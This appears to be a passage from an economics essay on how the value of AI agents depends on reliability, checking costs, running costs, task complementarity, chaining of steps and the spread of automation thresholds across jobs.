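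| Drafting a newsletter | $10 | $20 | 15% | 50% | $60 |
| The case above | $30 | $1,000 | 35% | 97% | $33 |
| Paying a supplier | $30 | $50,000 | 35% | 99.94% | $30 |
| Writing a long legal argument | $80 | $1,000 | 85% | 92% | $88 |

A newsletter editor can stop checking an agent that is wrong half the time, because a bad draft does little harm. If an uncaught failure costs less than the check, checking never pays. An employer whose agent handles payments has to keep checking it even if it gets 999 out of 1,000 right. If the cost of an uncaught failure, L, rises tenfold, the acceptable error rate falls to a tenth, and reaching that rate takes about 40 times the compute with the exponent of 0.62. At an L of $3,000, the autonomy threshold is 99 per cent, the level at which estimates of agents' time horizons are least certain.

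Raising an agent's reliability from the autonomy threshold to perfection adds r(1 + W/L), where r is the cost of a check, W the value of the task and L the loss from an uncaught failure. When L is large, this is little more than r. Once an agent is reliable enough to make payments unchecked, each further percentage point of reliability adds $501, but only 0.06 of a point remains, so the total gain is about $30. High stakes make the curve steeper without increasing this gain. The gain is largest where checking is expensive. The legal argument, for example, is worth only $7 to the employer at the autonomy threshold and $95 at perfection.

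The loss from a failure is hard to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, calculate it for a mistaken medical diagnosis from data on lawsuits. They use an average malpractice payout of $500,000, one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, two-thirds of lawsuits arising from genuine errors, and one error per 100 diagnoses, which gives an expected payout of $333 per error. But this counts only what the doctor's side pays, and most patients harmed by an error never sue. If a check cost $30, a clinic that used the $333 figure would stop checking once accuracy reached 91 per cent. If the harm to patients brought the loss to $10,000, checking would be worthwhile up to 99.7 per cent. The private and social thresholds for checking can differ a lot when someone other than the employer bears the loss.

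An employer who can't estimate L can instead calculate its break-even value. If the agent succeeds 98 per cent of the time and a check costs $30, dropping the check saves money only if an uncaught failure costs less than $1,500. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends publishing this kind of break-even figure alongside any claim about time saved, so that readers can compare it with what a failure would cost them.

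### How much to check

Few checks catch everything, and a reviewer can look quickly or carefully. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of having missed an error shrinks exponentially with the time spent looking. Let q be the model's error rate, m the average number of minutes it takes to find an error, R the minutes needed to repair it, and c the minutes it costs if nobody finds it. The best checking time is then

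m × ln(q / q\*), where q\* = m / (c − R)

If q is below q\*, the best choice is not to check. With m at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, q\* is 0.85 per cent.

If the reviewer follows this rule, 0.85 per cent of the finished work contains an error whether the model's error rate is 2 per cent or 20, because the reviewer spends less time checking a better model's work. Improving the model saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until checking stops. Each tenfold cut in the error rate saves about 11.5 minutes of checking. Going from 90 to 99 per cent accuracy therefore saves as much checking time as going from 99 to 99.9, if mistakes are costly enough that the work is still worth checking at 99.9 per cent, even though the first improvement is ten times as large on a benchmark.

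Value is still convex in reliability, but adjustable checking also removes the sudden bend at the autonomy threshold, so the slope changes gradually. By Lijo's formulas, an extra percentage point of accuracy saves 0.6 minutes in total at 90 per cent accuracy, 5.1 minutes at 99 per cent, and 6 minutes once checking has stopped. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, checking time falls only with the logarithm of compute. The value of a single task is then concave in compute from the moment the agent is worth using, including at the autonomy threshold. The earlier table's exception at that threshold depends on an all-or-nothing check.

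As long as someone reviews all of an agent's output, review time also limits how much the agent can speed up the work. Lijo calculates from the figures in *GDPval* that the work would have gone only 3.6 times as fast even if GPT-5 had never failed.

To stop checking safely, an employer needs to know the agent's success rate as well as the threshold. Under a standard statistical rule that Lijo applies, the employer needs 99 consecutive correct results to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3 per cent. For the supplier payments, it needs about 5,000. An agent with a true error rate of 1 per cent, well past the threshold of the worked example, still has only a 37 per cent chance of producing 99 correct results in a row. The employer would have been checking most of this work anyway, so the test adds little cost, but each new model or kind of task needs a new test. For rare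 tasks with high stakes, the employer may not collect enough results before the next model arrives.

Trusting an agent too much does more harm than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value appears to save about 12 minutes a task, but after the extra mistakes loses a net 33.5 minutes. A worker who believes the rate is ten times its true value loses 7 minutes. Lijo also had one AI model check briefs written by another, each containing nine figures from US companies' financial filings. When he told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked either nearly everything or nearly nothing, and switched close to the break-even point. When he told it a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5 per cent of its briefs went out with a wrong figure, up from none. This all-or-nothing behaviour resembles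 the simple threshold more than the gradual formula. But the result comes from a single model whose instructions stated the costs, and people may behave differently.

### What accuracy costs a firm

The thresholds show how reliable an agent has to be, but not whether that reliability is worth its price. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a study led from MIT with researchers at IBM, model a firm that chooses how accurate a system to build. They tested the cost side on image recognition. Starting from a model already trained on 500 categories of picture, they trained it further for particular tasks in 80 settings, which differed in the number of categories (from 2 to 500), the number of training images and the size of the model. They then fitted the formula

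loss = K × (A/D^x + B/T^y + E/M^z + G)

where D is the number of images, T the number of training steps, M the number of parameters, and the other letters are fitted constants. More of any input lowers the loss, but by less and less, so the cost of accuracy curves upward.

Li and colleagues assume that a system saves labour in proportion to the uncertainty it removes. A system as accurate as a typical worker takes over all of the visual part of the task, which they call full automation. If the system is less accurate, a person resolves the remaining uncertainty, which is partial automation. In radiology, for example, a system might narrow a scan down to a few possible conditions and leave the doctor to choose between them. A firm should keep improving its system until the next improvement would cost more than the wages it saves. Partial automation is cheapest if the firm reaches that point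 before the system matches a typical worker.

The fitted curves flatten quickly. Li and colleagues compare a small system with a medium one that uses four times as many images and, by their cost formula, 100 times the training compute. The medium system raises the share of labour saved from 80 to 91 per cent on a task with two categories, and from 35 to 75 per cent on a task with 500. Harder tasks gain more, but in both cases the labour saved grows by a much smaller factor than compute.

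To estimate how far firms would automate, Li and colleagues asked 3,778 people familiar with particular visual tasks how often workers make mistakes in them, then combined the answers with data on wages and firm sizes. If each firm builds its own systems, work accounting for only 10.8 per cent of the pay for these tasks is worth automating, 8.4 per cent partially and 2.4 per cent fully. Engineering alone costs about $3.5 million over five years, which is too expensive for nearly all small firms.

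Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome in the long run, but their figures support this only where firms can't share systems. If one system serves the whole economy, 99.6 per cent of the pay is worth automating, and full automation accounts for 95.8 per cent. Sharing spreads the cost of accuracy over many more tasks, while the labour saved per task stays the same. General-purpose language models are much closer to the shared case because one training run serves every customer, but adapting a model to each firm's work can still be expensive.

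Even when each industry group shares one system, some complex tasks remain only partly automated. Li and colleagues find that, with this sharing, image recognition could take over more than 24 per cent of an airport security screener's work, nearly all of it through full automation. It could take over about 6 per cent of the work of a zoologist, who may have to tell some 260 species apart, all through partial automation.

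Two features of the model limit what it can add to the argument about thresholds. First, Li and colleagues assume that labour savings rise smoothly up to the human standard. They include no separate cost for checking and no loss from uncaught failures, so the model can't produce a jump in value when checking stops. Second, the fitted constant G is −0.30, so with enough data, training and parameters the predicted loss would fall below zero, which is impossible. Li and colleagues present the formula as a description of the range they tested, so it is a poor guide to the cost of removing the last few errors, which matter most for the autonomy threshold.

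### What an hour of agent work costs

An agent also costs money every time it runs. In the December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord divides the cost of running a model on tasks at its 50 per cent horizon by the length of that horizon to get a cost per hour of skilled human work. If horizons triple while costs more than triple, agents become more expensive relative to people even as they manage longer tasks.

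His data come from a METR chart of the horizon each model reaches as spending per task increases. The human line is nearly straight, at about $120 an hour at best, while every model's curve eventually flattens. At their cheapest, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 40 cents an hour and o3 about $40. Models cost far more near the limits of their horizons, where Grok 4 rises to $13 an hour and o3 to $350. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour ones. In the break-even formula, an agent at $120 an hour costs as much as the work is worth, so it would not pay at any success rate, even without a check. At $13 an hour, the run costs only about 11 per cent of the task's value.

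Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, which Ord takes as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend. But he calls the correlation "weak, but clear", and the data are noisy. His chart covers only a handful of models, his definition of the point where a curve flattens is partly arbitrary, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date. METR also used the prices of the older o1 to estimate the costs of OpenAI's newer models, so the figures for o3 and GPT-5 may be several times too high.

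The method may also overstate the cost of a typical task. The spending on METR's chart is a limit per task, and a model's measured horizon depends partly on its successes on tasks much longer than the horizon. Suppose a model costs $10 to run on a typical two-hour task and $40 on an eight-hour one. Reaching a two-hour horizon may require a limit of $40, because the fitted horizon would be shorter without some successes on eight-hour tasks. Dividing $40 by two hours gives $20 an hour, although the model costs only $5 an hour on tasks of either length. Ord's figures are therefore better evidence of diminishing returns to spending on a given model than of agents becoming too expensive to use.

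Running costs also matter less when mistakes are expensive. In the worked example, an extra percentage point of success beyond the autonomy threshold is worth $11, more than twice the cost of the run. Zellinger and Thomson compared six models on difficult mathematics questions and found that reasoning models, which cost more to run, were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent. If waiting cost $10 a minute, they were the better choice only once a mistake cost more than $10. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that firms automating meaningful work should usually choose the most capable model, because errors are likely to cost them far more than computing.

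### Falling prices

A task that is too expensive for an agent today may soon be affordable. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the cost of reaching a given benchmark score changed from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models with the best combinations of price and score, the cost fell about 5-fold a year on hard science questions and 12-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for software repair was also about 5-fold, but it is based on so few models that the data are consistent with no fall. Costs fell faster at higher scores. On the science questions, they fell 31-fold a year in the top-scoring group and 1.7-fold in the bottom group.

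Some other estimates are higher. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen3 8B, a small open model, nearly matched the best score of April 2024 at less than a four-hundredth of the price (3.5 cents per million tokens instead of $15). But a price per token overstates the saving if the newer model writes more tokens per answer, as reasoning models do. Gundlach and colleagues count the tokens each model used, which they give as one reason their estimates are lower than some earlier ones. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which also compares models by running cost, suggests extending its calculation to include losses from failures that an expert doesn't catch or can't fix.

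Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best-scoring model available at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This cost can rise even as the price of inference falls. If the price falls tenfold but the next improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the best result costs ten times more. Higher spending was associated with about half of the measured progress on the science questions, but it made much less difference on software and mathematics.

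This suggests that high costs at the frontier mostly cause a delay. Ord's highest figure is $350 an hour for o3. If that figure is right and the cost of the same performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, it will reach the human rate of $120 an hour in about six to eight months, and a tenth of that rate in roughly one and a half to two years. The delay grows if each new model starts out more expensive relative to a person than the last. Each doubling of the starting cost adds about four or five months.

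Cheaper runs have little effect on the thresholds. In the worked example, an agent that cost nothing to run would lower the reliability threshold only from 35 to 30 per cent. The autonomy threshold would stay at 97 per cent, because it depends only on the cost of checking and the loss from a failure.

Cheaper checking would change much more. Suppose a second model could do the $30 check for $3 and still catch every failure, which it couldn't if the two models shared blind spots. The reliability threshold would drop to 8 per cent and the autonomy threshold would rise to 99.7 per cent. An agent with a 90 per cent success rate would be worth $82 a task instead of $55, and going from the autonomy threshold to 100 per cent success would add only $3.30. As checking gets cheaper, an agent delivers most of its value at a lower success rate, and autonomy adds less.

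## From automating tasks to automating whole jobs

Employers mostly pay for whole jobs, so an agent that needs no checking on one task may still change little about what they pay for. Much of the case for convex value rests on what happens when agents take over nearly all of a job. Suppose an agent takes over the tasks that used to fill a share f of a worker's time, at no cost, and the worker uses the freed time to produce more. Each unit of output then needs only 1 − f as much of the worker's time, so output per worker rises by a factor of

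1 / (1 − f)

Output per worker doubles when the agent does half the job, reaches 10 times its original level at 90 per cent, and reaches 100 times at 99 per cent. Going from 90 to 99 per cent therefore adds 90 times the original output, compared with one times for the first 50 per cent.

Even a little checking stops the factor from growing without limit. If reviewing the agent's work takes 5 per cent of the time each automated task used to need, the factor becomes 1 / (1 − f + 0.05f). That is about 6.9 at 90 per cent automation and 16.8 at 99 per cent, and it cannot exceed 20. The 3.6-fold limit that Lijo calculated for *GDPval* reflects the same effect with longer reviews.

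Output per worker is also a poor guide to value. If an employer sells a fixed amount, automating a share f of the work saves the same share of the wage bill, so savings rise linearly with automation. Going from 90 to 99 per cent automation saves only another 9 per cent of the original wages. Output per worker rises steeply because the same output is divided among fewer and fewer workers.

For value to be convex in f, customers have to buy more as the price falls. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker becomes able to make ten a day and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm dismisses nine workers. If customers buy far more calculators because they are cheaper, the firm may hire instead. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, roughly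 the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent.

The table shows how much customers gain, as a multiple of what they originally spent, assuming wages are the only cost, competition passes all savings on to customers, and the elasticity is the same at every price.

| Share of job automated | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
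| 90% | 0.9 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 4.6 | 99 |

The same automation is worth a hundred times more in the last column than in the first. But a gain that is convex in f is not necessarily convex in compute. If the share of the job that people still do shrinks as compute to the power −k, the gain is convex in compute only when k × (elasticity − 1) is above 1. At an elasticity of 1 or less, it is always concave. The value of k for whole jobs is unknown. If it were 0.62, the exponent that Ho and colleagues' fits imply for time horizons, the elasticity would have to exceed 2.6 for the gain to be convex in compute.

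### When the quality of tasks multiplies

The formula also treats tasks as separate, so that doing one badly has no effect on the worth of the others. Michael Kremer proposed the opposite in a 1993 paper, *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. He named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his production function, the qualities of the tasks multiply:

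output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Ten tasks at a quality of 0.95 multiply to an output of 0.60, and ten at 0.99 multiply to 0.90. The algebra is the same as for an agent's accuracy over many steps, but the factors are now parts of a job, which different people or machines may do.

Improvements reinforce each other when output is the product of the quality of each task. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who compares this to a chain in which making one link more reliable raises the value of improving all the others. If nine of ten tasks each have a quality of 0.95, raising the quality of the tenth by one percentage point adds 0.63 points to output. If the nine are each at 0.99, the same improvement adds 0.91 points.

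So output is convex in the common quality of the tasks, but much less convex in compute, because output can't rise above 1. If task quality follows the law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark accuracy, with an exponent of 0.62, output is convex in compute only while it is below about 7 per cent of its maximum. With an exponent of 1, the limit is about 14 per cent. In a ten-task job, 7 per cent corresponds to a quality of 0.77 on each task. Most of the convexity is therefore in a range where few employers would want the output.

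### Why automation can come in bundles

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's function to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. The employer can rent a machine that does a task at a given quality and price, and the worker then spreads the freed time over the remaining tasks, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. If machines take over k of n tasks, the time for each remaining task rises from h/n to h/(n − k), where h is the length of the working day.

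Let the worker's original quality on every task be 1, and let θ be the machine's quality. Output after automation is then

θ^k × (n / (n − k))^(n − k)

In a job with four tasks, automating one gives the worker a third more time for each of the other three. Their combined contribution rises by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.37. Output therefore rises as long as the machine is more than about 42 per cent as good at its task as the worker was.

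The same multiplication can make automating several tasks together profitable even when automating any one alone is not. In the made-up figures below, the machine for each automated task costs 1.4 times the job's original output. Each entry is output minus machine costs, before paying the worker.

| Machine quality | No tasks automated | One task | Two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
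| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.20 |
| 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.61 |

Until machine quality reaches about 0.975, the employer does best to automate nothing, and better machines have no value to it. At that point the best choice jumps straight to automating two tasks, even though the machines improve smoothly. Automating one task doesn't beat doing everything by hand until quality passes 1.01, and by then automating two is better still. Automating three or all four is never the best choice in this range.

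The value to the employer is flat up to 0.975 and then rises without a jump, because the old and new arrangements are equally good at that point. The machine seller's revenue, however, jumps there from zero to 2.8 times the job's original output. A supplier's revenue can therefore change far more abruptly than the value its customers get, and anyone who estimates value from revenue near such a point will overestimate how sharply value curves.

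Pay can also rise. At a machine quality of 1, the arrangement with two automated tasks leaves 1.20 for the worker and employer to share, compared with 1.00 before. Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise labour income because machines increase the value of the bottleneck tasks that people still do. Part of the value that better AI adds then goes to workers instead of the AI company.

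These effects depend heavily on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. A worker who already gets 95 per cent of a task right can't do it a third better by spending a third longer on it. In jobs like that, freed time is valuable mainly because the worker can handle more cases, so the 1 / (1 − f) formula applies again, and so does the question of whether there is demand for more cases.

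### The value of the last task

Imas also argues that employers have the most incentive to invest in automating jobs that have few tasks, or few left to automate. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million in software and reorganisation. In a job with 20 tasks, automating the first still leaves the employer needing a person for the other 19. If 19 are already automated, the same $10 million removes the whole wage bill. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who combine research, analysis, presentations and dealing with clients. A reader of the essay inferred that jobs with many tasks would become more and more valuable and then disappear almost overnight.

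That conclusion is too strong for large employers. A company with 100 clerks that automates half of each clerk's work can give the remaining work to 50 of them, saving half the wages before the last task is automated. The payoff is concentrated in the last tasks only where the leftover work can't easily move between people, as in a small office with one bookkeeper or a lorry that still needs a driver for the last mile.

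Philip Trammell, in a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), gives a different reason why the later tasks should matter more. Doing one task often makes a person better at the next. A programmer might spend four hours writing code and four debugging it. If a language model writes the code, but she debugs unfamiliar code at half the speed, debugging takes eight hours and she saves no time. If a model can debug too, she saves all eight hours. Trammell concludes that automating the second half of a job should have "much more of an impact" than automating the first.

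*Workflows and Automation* models clusters of related tasks. When a machine becomes able to do the first few tasks in a cluster, workers still do some of them by hand because the practice helps with the rest, so output hardly changes. Handing over the whole cluster becomes efficient only when machines can do the remaining tasks too. If machines also learn from experience and can do a wider range of tasks than any one person, automating two jobs raises output by more than twice as much as automating one. Of the mechanisms discussed here, this one comes closest to the convexity that AI developers hope for. Its strength depends on how much workers lose by not doing the earlier tasks themselves, which must vary a lot. In programming, for example, good tests or a clear explanation of the code would recover part of the loss.

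### Why counts of exposed tasks mislead

Researchers often estimate AI's effect on a job by counting the tasks it could help with. The best-known index, from the 2023 paper *GPTs are GPTs*, counts a task as exposed if access to a language model could at least halve the time it takes. By that measure, Imas reports, about 80 per cent of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19 per cent could see at least half affected.

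Such an index rises linearly with the number of exposed tasks, but output need not rise linearly with the number of automated tasks. The three jobs in the examples above would have the same score, yet automating half of the job doubles output under the simple formula, quadruples it in the four-task job with machines as good as the worker, and leaves it unchanged for the programmer. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements, such indices overstate how many workers AI will displace.

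The error can also go the other way once employers redesign jobs. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that ignoring redesign biases estimates based on exposure, and that the direction of the bias depends on whether employers split jobs up or combine them. Researchers have to measure that direction from how jobs change.

Occupations that lose routine tasks to computers can fare very differently. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who both lost such tasks in earlier computerisation. Accounting work became more specialised, and clerks' wages rose 39 per cent while their employment fell 32 per cent. Inventory work became open to more people, and clerks' wages fell 13 per cent while their employment grew 175 per cent.

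Outcomes can also differ within one occupation. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models workers who are better at some tasks than others and who must do every task in their job that machines don't. In the model, when language models take over information processing in office jobs, people who chose those jobs because they were good at it leave and lose pay, while colleagues who are better with customers stay and gain. For the model, Freund and Mann sorted about 19,000 detailed tasks into 38 categories and had a language model estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each category. One category took more than half the time in only 2 per cent of occupations. In the other 98 per cent, fully automating any single category would at most double output per worker by the simple formula, so larger gains require an agent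 good at several quite different things.

### Chains of steps without a person in between

An agent that is good at several neighbouring steps can save more than the time those steps take, because nobody has to check the work in between. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model this saving in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treating production as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and then check the result. The employer can also let AI run several steps in a row, called a chain, and have a person check only the last. For example, a data scientist might define a question, then let AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft a report. She would then check the report and present the findings.

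A chain succeeds only if every step in it does, so the success rates multiply, as in Kremer's function. The worker repeats the request until the result is right. If t is the time needed to prompt the AI and check the last step once, the expected time for the chain is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where each q is the AI's chance of getting one step right. One example in the paper has three steps, with the times here in minutes.

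| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is judged separately, only the last is worth giving to AI, and the job takes 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps and the worker checks only the final result, the job takes 15.6 minutes. AI then does the middle step even though it is bad at it, because having a person do that step would break the chain and bring back 25 minutes of work on the first step. Whether AI takes over a step therefore depends on the adjacent steps as well as on the step itself.

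The order of the steps matters for the same reason. Another of the paper's examples has four steps, two that suit AI and two that don't. If they alternate, all four are best done by hand, but if the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI does both.

The last two steps show how a chain can become worthwhile all at once. Demirer and colleagues set the AI's success rate at α on the easy step and α¹¹ on the hard one, so that α alone represents AI quality. Doing both steps by hand takes 14 minutes. Using AI on the easy step alone takes 6 + 4/α minutes, which is faster once α passes 50 per cent. Chaining the two takes 4/α¹² minutes, which becomes the quickest method when α reaches about 92.4 per cent. In the table, the failure rate on the easy step is halved repeatedly.

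| Failure rate, easy step | Success rate, hard step | Best method | Expected minutes | Saved by last halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 15% | AI on easy step | 10.8 | – |
| 8% | 40% | AI on easy step | 10.3 | 0.4 |
| 4% | 64% | Chain | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| 2% | 80% | Chain | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 90% | Chain | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5% | 95% | Chain | 4.2 | 0.3 |

An extra percentage point of AI quality saves about three seconds just below the threshold and more than a minute just above it. Demirer and colleagues call such points reorganization thresholds, and prove that the gains from better AI always diminish between them. If each halving of the failure rate takes about three times the compute, as with the exponent of 0.62, the halving that crosses the threshold saves by far the most time per unit of compute of any in the table, and each one after it saves less than the one before. A longer sequence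 of steps could have several thresholds, and the value curve would bend upward at each.

Chains can also remove handovers between people. An example in the February version of the paper by Demirer and colleagues measures cost as skill multiplied by time. An expert with a skill of 5 spends one hour on a step and another explaining it to a colleague with a skill of 2, who spends four hours on the next step. The total cost is 5 × 2 + 2 × 4, or 18. As AI gets better at the second step, the cost gradually falls to about 12.5. Once AI quality reaches 0.77, the cheapest option is for AI to run both steps and the less skilled worker to check the result, which removes both the expert and the handover. The cost then falls steeply towards 2.

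Much of that fall comes from letting someone without the expert's knowledge check the expert's part of the work. If the expert had to do the check, and it still took an hour, the chain would be worthwhile only above a quality of about 0.88, and the cost could not fall below 5. In the two-step example, a reviewer who had to inspect both steps would gain nothing from chaining them. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains might take longer to check, but that chaining is still worthwhile if the extra checking costs less than doing the added step separately. That condition seems plausible for a program with good tests, and is much less plausible for a report whose conclusion looks sensible but rests on the wrong data.

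The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which METR's repeated runs are not, and that running the AI costs nothing. The three-step chain succeeds only about once in four attempts, so it relies heavily on retries.

### What usage data say about chains

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions against records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. They used a database of roughly 18,000 tasks in more than 850 American occupations, and asked a language model to put each occupation's tasks in the order people would do them. As a check, they used 525 groups of business processes whose order practitioners had written down.

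Tasks done with AI tend to be next to each other. In the occupational data, runs of such tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than when the researchers shuffled the order at random. In the business processes, they averaged 1.16, also longer than chance. Among similar tasks in different occupations, those immediately before or after a task done with AI were more likely to involve AI themselves. Each such neighbour was associated with an increase of 4 to 6 percentage points, while tasks two places away made no clear difference.

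The third prediction was that people use AI less where the steps suited to it are scattered. This held in the business-process data. In the occupational data, the effect was significant in the February version of the paper, but the October estimates are small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect shows up only where the order of the steps is accurately recorded. That may be right, but the business-process data have a weakness too. The researchers had to guess whether AI does each step by matching it to the most similar occupational task.

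These are associations, as the paper says, and they bear only loosely on the argument about value. The records show that people used Claude for two neighbouring tasks, but not whether anyone checked the work in between, and the saving comes from skipping that check. People who are comfortable with AI may simply use it for every nearby task. The data also come from a study published in 2025, before agents could finish tasks that take a person a day, so an average run of 1.45 is weak evidence about the chains possible now. And since the tests compare occupations at one level of AI quality, they can't show whether gains speed up when quality crosses a threshold.

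### Weak tasks and redesigned jobs

The same models also support the sceptics' case. If an agent does nine tasks at a quality of 0.999 and the tenth at 0.6, Kremer's function gives an output of 0.59. Perfecting the nine strong tasks would raise it to only 0.60. A developer could therefore use a great deal of compute to improve a model's average performance, and raise its score on a capability index, with little or no gain in its value in this job. A person who does the tenth task at 0.95 raises output to 0.94, and so keeps a role in the job until the agent can do that task as well.

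Employers don't have to wait for an agent that can do the whole job, because they can rearrange the work. One specialist might do the difficult tenth of ten people's former jobs. But if handing a case to the specialist and back takes 10 per cent of the time the whole job used to take, automating 90 per cent of the job raises output per worker fivefold instead of tenfold. The quicker the handovers, the more employers gain from each improvement as it comes, instead of having to wait until the agent can do everything, and the smoother the value curve.

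How easy handovers are depends partly on how the organisation works. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, point out that AI makes decisions more variable, which causes trouble when other people's decisions depend on them. For instance, a restaurant that changes its menu daily based on a forecast also needs suppliers and cooks who can keep up. Dividing an organisation into modules that don't depend on each other reduces this problem. AI may also make handovers easier by writing summaries and documentation. But Demirer and colleagues argue in the February version that part of every handover depends on tacit or social knowledge that AI can't easily supply. They find no general answer to whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower, since it makes tasks easier both to combine and to separate.

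Some tasks may stay with people however capable the agents become, because customers want a person or someone has to answer for the result. Imas notes that American regulators have approved more than 870 AI tools for radiology, yet these mostly assist radiologists, who still handle difficult cases and talk to patients. But if a person must spend 5 per cent of the original time on a job, output per worker can still rise 20-fold, and at 1 per cent it can rise 100-fold. The gains stay small only if the part left to people is large, perhaps a quarter of the job or more.

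Even where single jobs have sharp thresholds, an employer with many kinds of work may not see a sudden jump in its total gain from AI. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) derives similar jumps in who does a task, but notes that whether workforces also change in steps depends on how the thresholds are spread across tasks, roles and firms, and on the cost and timing of adjustment. If 100 workflows become worth automating at 100 different levels of AI quality, the employer's total gain rises fairly smoothly. But if most of them require one ability that AI models lack, such as detecting their own mistakes, a model that acquires it could make dozens of workflows worth automating at once.

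## How gains add up across an economy

An economy contains many more kinds of work than a single employer does, so its thresholds are probably more spread out. Suppose that AI adds nothing to a job's output until capability c reaches that job's threshold, and adds a fixed amount afterwards. Let g(c) be the number of jobs whose thresholds are reached per unit of capability. The total gain V then rises at a rate proportional to g(c), so its curvature V″(c) is proportional to g′(c). Regardless of the sharp jump in each job's output, total value is convex in capability while each additional unit reaches more thresholds than the last, and concave once it reaches fewer.

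The table below shows a made-up example with a million jobs, whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points of capability.

| Capability | Compute | Jobs past their threshold | Added since last row | Added per extra unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1,350 | – | – |
| 30 | 10 | 22,750 | 21,400 | 2,378 |
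| 40 | 100 | 158,655 | 135,905 | 1,510 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 341,345 | 379 |
| 60 | 10,000 | 841,345 | 341,345 | 38 |
| 70 | 100,000 | 977,250 | 135,905 | 1.5 |

Value is convex in capability until half the jobs have crossed. It stops being convex in compute much sooner. By the earlier second-derivative test, g′/g has to exceed 1/a, where a is the capability gained when compute rises by a factor of e. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, this holds only while

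c < μ − s²/a

Here that point comes at 27 points, when about 1 per cent of jobs have crossed. For more than two further tenfold increases in compute, automation would seem to be speeding up, even though each unit of compute was adding less than the one before.

If the thresholds cluster more tightly, with a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 10, value stays convex in compute until about a third of the jobs have crossed theirs, and the middle 95 per cent of jobs cross while compute rises about sixfold instead of about 8,000-fold. Thresholds would cluster if many jobs depended on the same missing ability or the same change in the law. Convexity also lasts longer if jobs with higher thresholds are worth more, though perhaps not much longer. If a job's value doubles with every 10 points on its threshold, the turning point in the original example moves from 27 points to 34.

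### When some work stays scarce

Adding up jobs like this assumes that the gain in one doesn't depend on the others. But cheaper building designs are worth little without more builders. Economists measure this dependence by the elasticity of substitution, roughly the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. When it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either limits total output, much as a weak task does in an O-ring job.

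Let A be the output of work that AI does and H the output of work that only people can do, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, total output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/H)

If AI could do all of the work, A and H would instead add up, as Y = 0.5A + 0.5H. The table holds H at 1.

| AI output | Total with complements | Total with full substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
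| 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 50.5 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

If AI output and the economy's other output are complements, a tenfold increase in AI output multiplies total output by 1.8, and even an unlimited increase only doubles it. If AI output can fully substitute for the rest, total output has no ceiling but rises linearly with AI output, so value isn't convex in AI output in either case.

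Output grows less than proportionally with the number of AI workers if they have to share a fixed stock of buildings and machines. The computer scientist Boaz Barak models this case in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) with a standard formula in which output is proportional to the labour force raised to the power 0.6. In this formula, adding 10 million AI workers to an American labour force of about 160 million raises output by about 4 per cent, and doubling the labour force raises it by about 50 per cent.

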